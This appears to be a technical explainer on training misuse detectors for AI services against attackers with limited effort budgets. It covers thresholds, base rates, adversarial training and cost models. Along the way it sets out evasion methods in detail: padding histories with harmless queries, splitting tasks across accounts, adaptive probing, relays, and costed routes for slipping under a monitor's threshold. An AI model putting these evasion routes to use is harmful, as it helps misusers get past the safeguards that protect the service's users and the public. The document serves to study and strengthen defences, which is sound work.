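# How detectors trained against attackers with a fixed effort budget perform against more persistent attackers

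## Detectors, adversarial training and attacker budgets

A misuse detector is a model or rule that scores what people do with an AI service and flags those who seem to be using it for harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Companies that offer chatbots and coding agents run such detectors alongside the model. To prepare a detector for people who hide what they are doing, developers can train it against simulated attackers, but they have to limit how much hiding these attackers may do. For example, each simulated attacker might be allowed to add up to five harmless queries, such as requests for a recipe or travel advice, to those the harmful task needs, so that the account's history looks ordinary. Suppose the trained detector catches most of these attackers. A real attacker might still send fifty harmless queries, ten times the limit used in training.

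An effort budget is the limit on what an attacker may use to avoid detection, measured in queries, attempts, accounts, time or money. The developers set the simulated attackers' budget at five, but real attackers have no reason to keep to that limit. The training results don't show whether the detector catches an attacker who exceeds it.

### Scores, thresholds and rare attackers

A detector takes an input (a prompt, a conversation, or an account's whole history) and returns a score, higher for more suspicious inputs. A separate number, the threshold, turns the score into a decision. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the rule out for detectors that Google DeepMind built to spot prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. Each detector is a small classifier f that reads X, the internal activations of the Gemini model as it processes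 the prompt. The function σ squeezes the result, plus a constant b, into the range from 0 to 1, and the detector flags the prompt if

$$\sigma(f(X) + b) > \tau,$$

where τ is the threshold. A flag need not mean a refusal. In the system that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes, a score above the threshold sends the exchange to a second, more expensive classifier.

A detector's true-positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. A common way to set the threshold is to choose a false-positive rate, such as one harmless account in a thousand, find the score that only that share of harmless accounts exceeds, and then measure how many attacks exceed it. The false-positive rate stays at the chosen level only while harmless traffic stays the same. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of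 Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, used real chat logs to look for groups of accounts working together to copy a model. Thresholds set once on early weeks to give a false alarm in 1% of weeks gave one in 12% of later weeks that contained no attack.

Small false-positive rates matter because attackers are rare. Take a service with 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers, and a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 90 attackers. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900 accounts, which is about 1,000 people who did nothing wrong. Of roughly 1,090 flags, 90 are right, or about 8%. Changing one rate at a time shows which of them drives the result:

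| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Attackers flagged | Harmless accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 30 | about 1,000 | 3% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

The second row could be the position of a company whose attackers have outspent the training budget. If it lowers the threshold to catch them again, it may end up in the third row, with ten thousand wrongly flagged customers. (How far the false-positive rate would really rise depends on the detector.)

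Developers take this asymmetry into account. When Kramár and colleagues pick a threshold, they give a false alarm on everyday prompts ten times the weight of a missed attack. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refuses 0.05% of real traffic, which is still 500 refusals per million queries. Test sets can hide the problem of false alarms because they often contain a much larger share of attackers than real traffic does. *A Utility-Preserving Obfuscation Approach for YouTube Recommendations* (2022) studies ordinary users who protect their privacy by feeding YouTube decoy videos. The researchers trained a detector on equal numbers of users with and without decoys. Its precision (the share of flags that are right) rose as they raised the decoy users' share of the test population from 1% to 50%. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of attackers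 in the test set.

### Why one query at a time is not enough

Attackers can split many harmful tasks into requests that each look harmless, a tactic known as decomposition. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, cite people who used language models to win remote jobs under false identities. They committed the fraud by combining requests that honest applicants make every day, such as for help with cover letters and interview questions.

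The same benchmark measures detection by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing. Llama Guard, an off-the-shelf safety classifier, reached 0.60 on the pieces of decomposed biology and cybersecurity questions. Training it on examples of these attacks raised its AUC to 0.76, while the same kind of training brought it to 0.89 on ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. A weak classifier may explain part of the gap, but no classifier of single prompts can tell an attacker from an honest user when both send the same words.

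A stateful detector evaluates many queries together, across conversations or accounts. Brown and colleagues collected up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a language model judge them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. For the fine-tuned Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. These results assume that the provider can trace a person's queries to one account.

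That assumption does not always hold. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) describe a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. The attackers used a coding agent to target about thirty organisations, and split the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks that resembled defensive security work. The researchers' monitor groups similar activity from different accounts and passes suspicious groups to a language model. In simulated traffic with a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attack campaigns at a false-positive rate of 1.47%, against 55% for the best monitor that read one context at a time. That false-positive rate would still mean 14,700 wrongly refused conversations in a million, and most services should expect a far smaller share of harmful conversations than the simulation used.

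Analyzing more accounts together also turns up more harmless coincidences, because students share homework deadlines and companies run scripts. Khilar therefore argues that a campaign can be detected only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive group of ordinary users that week. In that study, harmless groups running a standard mathematics test through the model set off the alarm in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as the simulated copying campaigns Khilar added to the chat logs.

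### The adversarial training objective

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks generated against it, usually in a loop, with new attacks as the model changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the standard statement of the goal. In a notation that also suits query histories, it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

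In this formula, (x, y) is an example with its correct label, here an input and the answer "attack" or "harmless". The attacker replaces x with a disguised version x′, chosen from the set of allowed versions A(x). L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and θ is the model's adjustable parameters. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed version produces. The expectation 𝔼 averages that worst-case loss over examples drawn from the data, and the outer minimum is the smallest average that can be reached by adjusting θ. For an image classifier, x′ is the picture with small numbers added to its pixels, while for a detector that reads histories, it would be the same history with extra queries in it.

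The set A(x) defines the attacker. Mądry and colleagues call the choice of this set the attack model, and they state that a small loss guarantees only that no *allowed* attack will fool the network. With a limit of five extra queries, A(x) contains every disguised version of the history x that adds zero to five queries. A version that adds fifty is never included in the inner maximum, so it has no influence on the parameters, and the loss on it can take any value.

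A detector trained against attackers with a fixed budget may give more persistent attackers low scores. Suppose an attack needs ten queries, and the detector in effect measures the share of a user's history that is suspicious. If the attacker adds five harmless queries, the share is 10 out of 15, or 67%. If the attacker adds fifty, it is 10 out of 60, or 17%, and a threshold that separated attackers from ordinary users at five may now be too high to catch the attacker. A detector that counts suspicious queries would count ten in both cases, so the extra queries would not affect it. Both detectors could have the same excellent results at five extra queries, so the training objective gives no reason to prefer the one that counts.

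Even within the allowed set of attacks, the guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory, because developers may not find the worst attack and have only a finite sample of examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier that resisted nearly every allowed attack on its training pictures. Its accuracy against attacks under the same limit was 47% on new pictures, about 50 points lower than on the training pictures.

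Adversarial training began in image classification, where tiny changes to the pixels can make a model mislabel a picture. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) traces it to work from 2014 that mixed altered images into the training data, with the min-max form following in 2015. The budget there, ε, is the most that any pixel may change, and it has a natural limit because people cannot see changes below a certain size. The same survey notes that larger changes easily defeat models trained at a smaller ε. Extra queries have no such natural limit. A harmful task is equally harmful after five unrelated questions or five hundred, so any limit has to come from a judgement about how much effort attackers are willing to make.

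### How real attackers exceed the assumption

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. It can occur without anyone trying to cause it. One of the detectors that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 9.98% of short attacks but 87.88% of attacks placed inside very long prompts full of computer code. Adding long prompts to the training data reduced the second figure to 1.34%, at 22 times the training cost. These results concern single prompts, so they are indirect evidence about account histories, though detecting harmful content buried in harmless material is a similar problem. An attacker who puts in more effort than the training budget allowed for also causes a distribution shift, but can choose its direction and keep increasing it.

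Attackers can do this in three ways, which call for different remedies. The simplest is longer obfuscation, in which the attacker uses more of a disguise from the detector's training data. Obfuscation here means any change that makes an attack harder to recognise but keeps its purpose. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) tested padding with harmless queries against an image-classifier defence that stores the last 50 queries. Attackers who put more than 35 harmless queries between their attacking rounds succeeded almost every time, though they had to pay for the additional queries. For chat accounts, Khilar found that mixing natural prompts into every attacking account cut one detector's weekly detection rate from 0.85 to between 0.21 and 0.24. Neither defence had been adversarially trained on such padding, so these results don't show how a detector trained on five extra queries would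 perform against fifty.

An attacker can also make more attempts, each of which may stay within the training budget. If a detector catches 90% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Real attempts are seldom independent. A persistent attacker, who keeps trying after failures, may also be adaptive and use the detector's responses to choose the next attempt. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 47.2% for an attacker with a fixed approach and 99.4% for one who learned only from whether the service allowed or blocked each request. Repetition can also help the defender if something connects the attempts. The 2026 monitor from Brown and colleagues flagged jailbreaks more often as related attempts accumulated across sessions, because attackers reused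 variants of the same prompt.

Finally, an attacker can switch to a kind of attack that no training budget covers. A detector that reads one account at a time can still miss a task spread over twenty accounts, whether it trained against fifty extra queries or five hundred. Researchers estimate this weakness with a held-out attack family, a class of attack that they keep out of training and use only for testing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) applies this method to a detector that uses hardware measurements to spot concealed AI training. It uses 20 families of evasion, training on all but one and testing on the one left out. The procedure covers only families that somebody has already thought of. Open-ended attacks by people can uncover others. Six people spent two months trying to beat successive versions of the monitor built by Brown and colleagues. They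 found, among other things, that changes of vocabulary could scatter one campaign over several groups and delay its review, so the developers changed the grouping method.

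## Defining the attacker's effort budget

Before training a detector, developers have to choose a unit for the attacker's effort budget, because the unit determines which real attackers the simulated ones resemble.

### What can be counted

Each quantity in this table can serve as the unit of a budget, though a defender sees most of them only in part.

| Unit | What a defender can observe | What a cap on it leaves out |
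|---|---|---|
| Extra queries | Every query, but not which ones are there to hide the others | The length of the task, and how natural the extra queries look |
| Extra queries per useful query | A rough estimate, from the share of suspicious queries | The total, since a long campaign leaves more evidence at the same ratio |
| Attempts | Refused or flagged requests, if something connects them | What the attacker learns between attempts |
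| Rounds of adaptation | Changes from one attempt to the next | Practice on the attacker's own computers |
| Accounts | The number of accounts, but not how many belong to one attacker | The price, age and quality of each account |
| Money | Payments to the provider | Payments to anyone else, and stolen cards |
| Time | When each request arrives | Parallel work, and preparation before the first request |
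| Usefulness lost through hiding | Nothing directly, so developers have to measure it in tests | Attackers who need only part of the result |

Developers who simulate an attack know which queries are extra because they added them, but an investigator looking at real traffic has to guess. Even the number of useful queries depends partly on the attacker. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes decomposition, in which an attacker splits a task into pieces, has a strong model behind the provider's safeguards answer them, and combines the answers with a weak model on the attacker's own computer. Splitting the task into smaller pieces takes more useful queries to get the same result, and the provider never sees what the weak model does.

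*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who train a model on the answers of another, which is called distillation. It treats all work on the attacker's own computers as free, because a provider cannot limit it. It counts the attacker's calls to the provider (the query budget) separately from the number of different prompts the attacker has (the data budget). The separation is useful because good prompts are often harder to get than more calls. An attacker with 1,000 good prompts and a budget of 3,000 calls can send each prompt three times, while one with 3,000 prompts and 1,000 calls has to choose which prompts to send.

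An attacker's local work can greatly reduce detection. In one of Khilar's tests on chat logs, the attacker privately estimated the detector's statistic and used the estimate to order the prompts. Weekly detection fell from 80% to 31%. The attacker added no harmless queries, so this effort would count as zero in a budget measured in extra queries.

### Five extra queries in short and long tasks

Suppose one harmful task needs three queries and another needs three hundred. If the attacker adds five harmless queries to each, the share of queries that serve the task drops to 38% (3 of 8) in the short task, but only to 98% (300 of 305) in the long one. To reach 38% in the long task, the attacker would have to add 500 harmless queries.

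That suggests a cap on the ratio of extra to useful queries, but a ratio has its own problem, because evidence accumulates. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, models a monitor that becomes more certain with every query an account sends. If each query carries an average signal ε, then v queries give a score of about z = ε√v, where z is the number of standard deviations from harmless behaviour. The model extends easily to padding. If extra queries add noise but no signal, an account with u useful and e extra queries scores

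$$z \approx \frac{\varepsilon u}{\sqrt{u+e}}.$$

With invented values of 0.3 for ε and 3 for the threshold, the three-query task scores 0.5 and goes undetected without any extra queries. The task with 300 useful queries scores 5.2. Adding five extra queries leaves the score at about 5.2, and lowering it to 3 takes 600. A task with 3,000 useful queries would need 87,000 extra ones. The required ratio of extra to useful queries is 0, 2 and 29 for the three tasks, so no single ratio represents the same difficulty for all of them.

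Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, built a detector that examines batches of traffic for attempts to copy a model. In tests on real text, they kept the attacker's share of the traffic at 5% and varied the batch size. The detector caught 1.2% of contaminated batches of 100 queries, which each contained five attacking queries, and 74.4% of contaminated batches of 1,500, which each contained 75.

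A budget is therefore easier to interpret if it gives both numbers, for example "up to 600 extra queries on tasks that need 300". It should also give the number of accounts, since an attacker can spread the work instead of padding it. In Khilar's model, n queries stay under a threshold z* if the attacker divides them among at least

$$M^* = \frac{n\varepsilon^2}{z^{*2}}$$

accounts. With the same invented values, that is three accounts for the 300-query task. Two more accounts protect the attacker as well as 600 extra queries do, and which of the two the attacker prefers depends on the prices.

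### Turning the counts into one cost

A simple formula puts the different kinds of effort on one scale:

$$C = p_q Q + p_a M + L.$$

Q is the total number of queries, including extra ones and failed attempts, and p_q is the price per query. M is the number of accounts, and p_a is the price per account. L is the value the attacker loses because hiding makes the result less useful.

The next table applies the formula to the 300-query task, using invented prices of two cents per query, $10 per account and $2,000 for the finished result. The last row assumes that the attacker can't send more than 300 queries and so replaces half of them with harmless ones, which reduces the result's value by a quarter. The monitor flags accounts that score above 3.

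| Attacker's choice | Queries | Accounts | Value lost | Total cost | Score per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hiding | 300 | 1 | $0 | $16.00 | 5.2 |
| Five extra queries | 305 | 1 | $0 | $16.10 | 5.2 |
| 600 extra queries | 900 | 1 | $0 | $28.00 | 3.0 |
| Three accounts, no extra queries | 300 | 3 | $0 | $36.00 | 3.0 |
| Half of the 300 queries replaced | 300 | 1 | $500 | $516.00 | 2.6 |

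A detector trained against attackers who make five extra queries is trained against attackers who spend ten cents on hiding. By spending another $11.90, for a total of 600 extra queries, an attacker escapes this monitor and keeps a result worth $2,000. If accounts cost $2 instead of $10, using three accounts brings the attacker's total cost to $12, compared with $20 for making 600 extra queries on one account. A budget that counts only extra queries then leaves out the cheapest way to hide.

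The formula has no term for time, but it is easy to add one by pricing each day of delay. At a quota of 100 queries a day, the task takes three days without padding and nine days with 600 extra queries. The difference may matter to a criminal with a deadline and hardly at all to a patient one. Attempts and rounds of adaptation are counted through the queries and accounts they use up, such as a banned account that costs the attacker p_a to replace. Defenders rarely know these prices, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation for a low and a high guess and see whether the cheapest route changes.

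### What hiding costs in measured cases

L is the hardest term to estimate. Most measurements come from model extraction, in which an attacker sends a model many prompts and trains a copy (the student) on the answers. Researchers can test the student to measure how much worse it performs when the attacker tries to avoid detection. For other kinds of misuse, such as help with a cyberattack, these figures are only indirect evidence.

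Khilar's chat-log study measured detection and usefulness for the same campaigns. The traffic came from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and the study treated each hashed IP address as an account. Khilar added campaigns of 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week, with no account busier than a typical user. Khilar developed the detectors on 24 test weeks, then froze them and ran them once on 17 later weeks. Attackers made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in each test window. That share is far higher than on a real service, so the results make detection look easier than it would be in practice.

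Khilar measured the value of each campaign by training a small student model on the prompts and answers the campaign would have collected, then testing the model on school mathematics problems. The model solved 3.5% of them before this training. A campaign of 3,000 mathematics queries raised that by 10.4 percentage points. When harmless prompts took up half of the 3,000, the gain was 7.6 points, which is 27% smaller. The reduction was 48% for campaigns of 1,000 queries and 24% for campaigns of 10,000. It shrinks because additional useful queries add less in larger campaigns, so losing half of them matters less.

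These losses depend on the total number of queries being fixed. The student learned nothing from the harmless prompts, and a padded campaign did about as well as an unpadded one of half the size. An attacker who can double the number of queries therefore recovers most of the loss. The cost formula should count the same padding either as lost value or as additional queries, but not both.

Making half of a campaign padding was not enough to escape every detector. The campaigns that escaped all of them lost at least 58% of the gain. One consisted of real users' prompts, with mathematics questions over-represented, and gained 2.2 points. For another, a language model rewrote mathematics problems in the style of real users, but a classifier labelled only 7.9% of the rewrites as user-like. Khilar then sampled the rewrites to match real prompts as closely as possible. The resulting campaign gained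 4.4 points, the most of any that escaped every detector. It was equivalent to only about 151 distinct prompts, so in the terms of Libon and colleagues, its data budget ran out long before its query budget.

The 58% is weak evidence of how much attackers in general lose by hiding. It comes from one small student model, one set of 400 problems and two training runs, and a gain of 4.4 points is only about 18 problems. The model that wrote the disguised prompts was also small, and an attacker with a much better one might lose less.

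The detector that Liu and colleagues built gives a second estimate. It turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares a batch of new traffic (x) with a batch of earlier harmless traffic (y):

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}.$$

The function k measures how similar two queries are, and the bars stand for averages over pairs. If both batches contain the same mixture of topics, queries are as similar across the batches as within them, and the result is close to zero. With a threshold set using only harmless batches, the detector flagged 0.3% of harmless batches and 59% of batches in which 5% of the queries came from an attacker, across fourteen combinations of attack and normal traffic.

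In one of these settings, where the attacker copies a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the researchers also let the attacker choose queries that resembled normal traffic. When the attacker sent 5% of the traffic, detection fell from 84% to 70% with one selection method and to 78% with another. Both methods also reduced the copied model's accuracy, from 76.4% to about 67%. Since guessing gets about half of such reviews right, the copy lost roughly a third of its advantage over guessing. Once the attacker's share reached 10%, the detector caught every batch with either method or neither. Liu and colleagues call the test representative rather than exhaustive, and a stronger attacker might evade detection with less loss of accuracy.

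Attackers' effort has also been measured in accounts and time. Khilar cites SEAT, an earlier detector for attacks on image models, which forced adaptive attackers to use 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. The later study by Khilar looked for groups of accounts run by the same software, using only the times at which requests arrive and answers finish. Adding random waits of up to 15 seconds reduced the work each of the attackers' programs could do by 72%, and the detector still found the group. An attacker can therefore put in a great deal of effort and still be detected, so developers should check that the simulated attackers who put in the most effort are also the hardest to detect.

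### Capability held at first detection

A weekly detection rate doesn't show how much an attacker has gained before being caught. Khilar measures this as capability held at first detection, which is how much the student has gained from the number of queries sent by the median week in which a detector first raises the alarm. The table gives the results for two of the detectors, in percentage points. The two-scale test searches for groups of accounts that concentrate on a broad topic without sending near-duplicates. Hollowed selection searches for accounts that differ from ordinary traffic in the same direction, however small the difference, and padding does little to change that direction.

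| Detector and test weeks | Gain at first alarm, no padding | Gain at first alarm, half padding |
|---|---|---|
| Two-scale, development weeks | 8.8 (week 1) | 9.5 (week 3) |
| Two-scale, later weeks | 8.8 (week 1) | no alarm in 16 weeks |
| Hollowed selection, development weeks | 8.8 (week 1) | 7.9 (week 2) |
| Hollowed selection, later weeks | 8.8 (week 1) | 5.6 (week 1) |

Whether hiding benefits an attacker depends on the detector as well as on the attacker. Against the two-scale test, padding slowed the student's learning but delayed the alarm enough that the attacker gained more overall. Against hollowed selection on the later weeks, the same padding left the attacker with less, because the alarm still came in the first week.

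The weekly alarm rule is generous, because over 16 of the later weeks it also raised alarms in a quarter of the runs with no campaign. A stricter rule keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%. Under that rule, the two-scale test did not catch the unpadded campaign until week 3, by which time the campaign had gained 12.7 points. Khilar did not measure hollowed selection under the stricter rule.

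For other misuse, the equivalent measure would be how much of the harmful task the attacker has finished when the detector first flags them. A detector that needs eight queries to recognise an attack cannot stop a task that takes three, however high its final detection rate.

### The matched-utility budget

None of these measurements determines where developers should set the cap. Libon and colleagues derive one from the behaviour of legitimate users. They study antidistillation sampling, a defence that alters a model's answers so that a student model trained on them learns less. This also makes more answers wrong, so legitimate users have to ask some questions again. An attacker has no reason to accept a stricter limit than a legitimate user would. The matched-utility budget is therefore the number of prompts multiplied by the average number of queries a legitimate user needs to get a correct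 answer.

If the defended model is right 70% of the time and every try is independent, a user needs an average of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, queries per prompt to get a correct answer. For the researchers' 5,231 prompts, the budget would be about 7,500 queries. Some prompts are much harder than others, so the researchers estimated the average from repeated attempts. They left out prompts that the model failed to solve in 16 tries, so the true budget is larger than their estimate.

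How well the defence appeared to work depended on the attacker's budget. In the original evaluation, the attacker could make only one query per prompt and could not clean up the answers, and the student's accuracy fell by about 40%. Deleting repeated passages from the answers, which requires no extra queries, recovered much of the loss. At the defence's three weakest settings, allowing twice as many queries as prompts almost restored the student's accuracy. At stronger settings, the matched-utility budget had the same effect, though the researchers estimated this from the budgets they had tested instead of running it directly. A stronger defence also gives the attacker a larger budget, because honest users have to retry more often.

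The same reasoning can guide the budget for a detector that reads query histories, although Libon and colleagues did not study one. Suppose ordinary customers send 40 unrelated questions for every ten technical ones. An attacker whose task needs ten technical queries can then add 40 unrelated ones and look like a typical customer. A training budget of five extra queries would assume an attacker who sends fewer unrelated questions than ordinary customers do. Normal use therefore sets a minimum for the budget, 40 extra queries in this example, but does not set a maximum.

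### When hiding is almost free

An attacker that needs few useful answers loses little by hiding its prompts among ordinary chat. One student model in Khilar's tests already had most of the mathematical skill and only had to learn the answer format. It gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics prompts, and the same amount when half of the 100 prompts were ordinary chat. Increasing the total to 900 prompts brought no clear improvement in either case.

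Hiding also takes little effort when the attacker has real users. Khilar's hidden campaigns lost value because they ran out of prompts that were both useful and natural. A relay, which passes on its customers' requests and can keep the answers, receives a steady supply of such prompts. Khilar cites Anthropic's report of a relay that forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. If a relay's traffic has the same statistical pattern as ordinary users' traffic, no detector that uses only queries can distinguish the two. Khilar did not simulate a relay, and a real one might be detectable if it mixes several customers' conversations in one account.

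The provider's rules sometimes determine how much evading detection slows an attacker. In the timing study by Khilar, attackers escaped detection by keeping each program on its own account. This did not slow them down under generous quotas. When quotas were tight and the attackers could run only a few programs at once, they ran at 55–61% of their normal speed.

Padding leaves most harmful tasks intact, so L is usually zero and the attacker pays only for the queries. On a flat-rate subscription with unused capacity, extra queries are free. In that case, developers can't defend a low cap by saying that more hiding would be too expensive. They can still train with one, but they should say they chose it to simplify the simulation, not because real attackers have that limit.

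Libon and colleagues suggest comparing the attacker's costs with the next-best alternative. Suppose the attacker in the $2,000 example could get the same result for $400 from a freely available model without safeguards. The monitored service is worth using as long as it costs less than that, which leaves $384 for hiding, or 19,200 extra queries at two cents each. At 100 queries a day, one account would need more than six months to send them. The quota and the attacker's patience would limit the padding long before the money ran out, unless the attacker bought more accounts at $10 each.

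## Training a detector against a fixed budget

Once developers have chosen a limit of k extra queries, they can train a detector that reads query histories in a loop. They collect harmless and harmful histories, let a simulated attacker add at most k queries to each harmful one, and check that the altered history still serves the attacker's purpose. They then add the histories that the detector missed to the training data, retrain it, set its threshold using only harmless histories, and repeat the process with new attacks.

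The best-documented detectors follow only parts of this loop. Researchers have adversarially trained one detector for malicious instructions in text and another for malicious software packages, but neither reads query histories. The 2026 monitor from Brown and colleagues reads them across many accounts, but people improved it by hand instead of retraining it against simulated attackers. Much of the evidence about each step is therefore indirect.

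### The objective with a budget of k

For a harmful history h, let A_k(h) be the set of histories that an attacker can make by inserting at most k harmless queries without spoiling the task. The objective is then

$$\min_{\theta}\;(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(h,y)}\big[L(\theta,h,y)\big]\;+\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{h\,\text{harmful}}\Big[\max_{h'\in A_k(h)}L(\theta,h',1)\Big].$$

The first term is the average loss on unaltered histories, where the label y is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The second is the average loss on harmful histories after the attacker has made the allowed additions that raise the loss most. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the altered histories count. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) uses a weight of this kind for its detector. The formula has no maximum over harmless histories because ordinary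 users aren't trying to avoid detection.

There are too many options to find the maximum by trying them all. With ten queries in the history, a pool of 10,000 harmless queries and k = 5, there are more than 10²³ ways to add five. The simulated attacker can search only some of them, so the highest loss it finds may be well below the true worst case.

Because the attacker may add at most k queries, and can always add fewer, raising k can never lower the maximum for a given detector. An attacker who has to use the whole budget can do worse with a larger one. In *A Utility-Preserving Obfuscation Approach for YouTube Recommendations*, the detector's precision and true-positive rate both rose as decoys made up more of a user's viewing history, because heavy use of decoys was itself easy to recognise. If detection improves as k grows, the simulated attacker is probably adding queries it would do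 better to leave out.

### Collecting the histories

The harmless histories used in training determine which ordinary users the detector learns not to flag. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests AdvGuard, a detector of attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, on attacks mixed into three public collections of conversations. AdvGuard caught 98–99% of the attacks in each collection. Its false-positive rate was 0.10% on OASST1, 1.19% on ChatAlpaca and 3.40% on WildChat, the most varied of the three. A developer who had tested only on OASST1 would expect 100 false alarms per 100,000 harmless queries, but could get 3,400 on traffic like WildChat's.

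Harmful histories need variety as well, or the detector may learn incidental patterns in how the developers made them. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik had a language model write the ordinary documents, the users' requests and the attackers' goals separately, then combined them and put the malicious instructions at random positions. It makes sense to randomise the position of extra queries too. If the simulated attacker always adds them at the end, the detector can learn to recognise that position and will fail when a real attacker puts them somewhere else.

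Developers also have to decide which queries belong to one history. Sun and colleagues point out that splitting an attack over several histories can let it through, while merging unrelated harmless requests can make them look like an attack. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) describes a way to train the grouping. The researchers trained a small text encoder, which turns text into lists of numbers, to give similar numbers to pieces of the same harmful task. Their training data included three rewrites of each piece. The encoder found related pieces better than every off-the-shelf encoder they compared it with, including when the wording had changed.

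A related choice is how much history the detector reads. *D-ADD* (2025), which describes a detector of attempts to copy a model, notes that a longer window gives more reliable statistics, while a shorter one is harder to dilute with harmless queries. If the detector keeps only the most recent queries, an attacker can displace the evidence by sending enough harmless ones, and retraining can't recover it. The detector in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* avoids this by keeping each user's most suspicious prompts instead of the latest ones.

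### Choosing k and the simulated attacker

Normal use sets a minimum for k, but choosing a value above that minimum requires a judgement about real attackers. If k is too low, detection may fall steeply just above the limit. If k is too high, the most heavily padded attacks look just like harmless histories, and the detector has to give similar inputs opposite labels. A drop in the share of unpadded attacks caught at the same false-positive rate is a sign of this problem.

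How well the attacker chooses its k queries matters as much as their number. A simple simulated attacker adds random harmless queries, while a stronger one tries many additions and keeps those that lower the detector's score the most. If a different attacker with the same k evades the detector far more often than the one used in training, the training attacker was too weak.

A stronger simulation takes more resources, so it is useful to know how well a crude one works. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik tested this on AI agents that read web pages and emails for a user and may come across instructions that an attacker has planted. Their detector scores each sentence and deletes suspicious ones before the agent reads the text. It represents each sentence as two lists of numbers, one for the sentence alone and one for how it changes the meaning of the user's request and the surrounding text.

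The detector was trained against two simulated attackers. One directly changed the numbers representing a sentence, by up to 25% of their average size, in the direction that made the sentence look more harmless. The changed numbers need not correspond to any sentence a person could write. The other was a language model that rewrote each planted instruction three times in each of seven styles, without feedback from the detector. The stronger attacker used for testing was a language model that rewrote each instruction over six rounds and learned from the result of each attempt.

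The table gives results on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and the harder AgentDyn, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. "Tasks done" is the share of users' tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, and "attacks" is the share of the test attacker's attempts that succeeded. The weight is α.

| Attacker in training | Weight | AgentDojo: tasks done | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDyn: tasks done | AgentDyn: attacks |
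|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| Changed numbers | 1% | 49.4% | 4.2% | 24.7% | 6.9% |
| Rewrites | 1% | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| Changed numbers | 5% | 44.0% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Rewrites | 5% | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Changed numbers | 10% | 44.0% | 1.9% | 6.7% | 2.4% |
| Rewrites | 10% | 24.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Without a detector, the agent completed 65.8% of tasks on AgentDojo, where 52.5% of attacks succeeded, and 46.7% of tasks on AgentDyn, where 35.1% of attacks succeeded. Most of the protection therefore came from the detector as it was before adversarial training.

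The two training attackers gave similar results at a weight of 1%, and both helped against a test attacker that could adapt, even though neither of them could. This is encouraging for developers who can't run a strong simulation, though six rounds is still a small budget. Changing the numbers in query histories directly has another drawback, because nobody can say how many extra queries a 25% change represents. A developer who does this no longer knows what k the detector trained against.

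### Checking that the attack still works

Extra queries usually leave a harmful task intact. However, they may change the model's answers if they are in the same conversation as the task, and under a quota each one takes the place of a useful query, as in Khilar's padded campaigns. If developers train the detector on altered histories that no longer serve the attacker, it learns to flag harmless behaviour, and false alarms rise among users with a similar mix of queries.

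The most direct check is to run a sample of the altered attacks in a test environment. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, came close to this for a detector of malicious packages on PyPI, a public repository of Python software. They disguised malicious packages with changes designed to preserve what the code does, wrote automatic tests for the changes, and confirmed that the changes worked on some real malicious packages. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik told their language model to preserve the attacker's goal, then discarded only duplicates and answers that their software couldn't read, so a rewrite that no longer worked could still get through.

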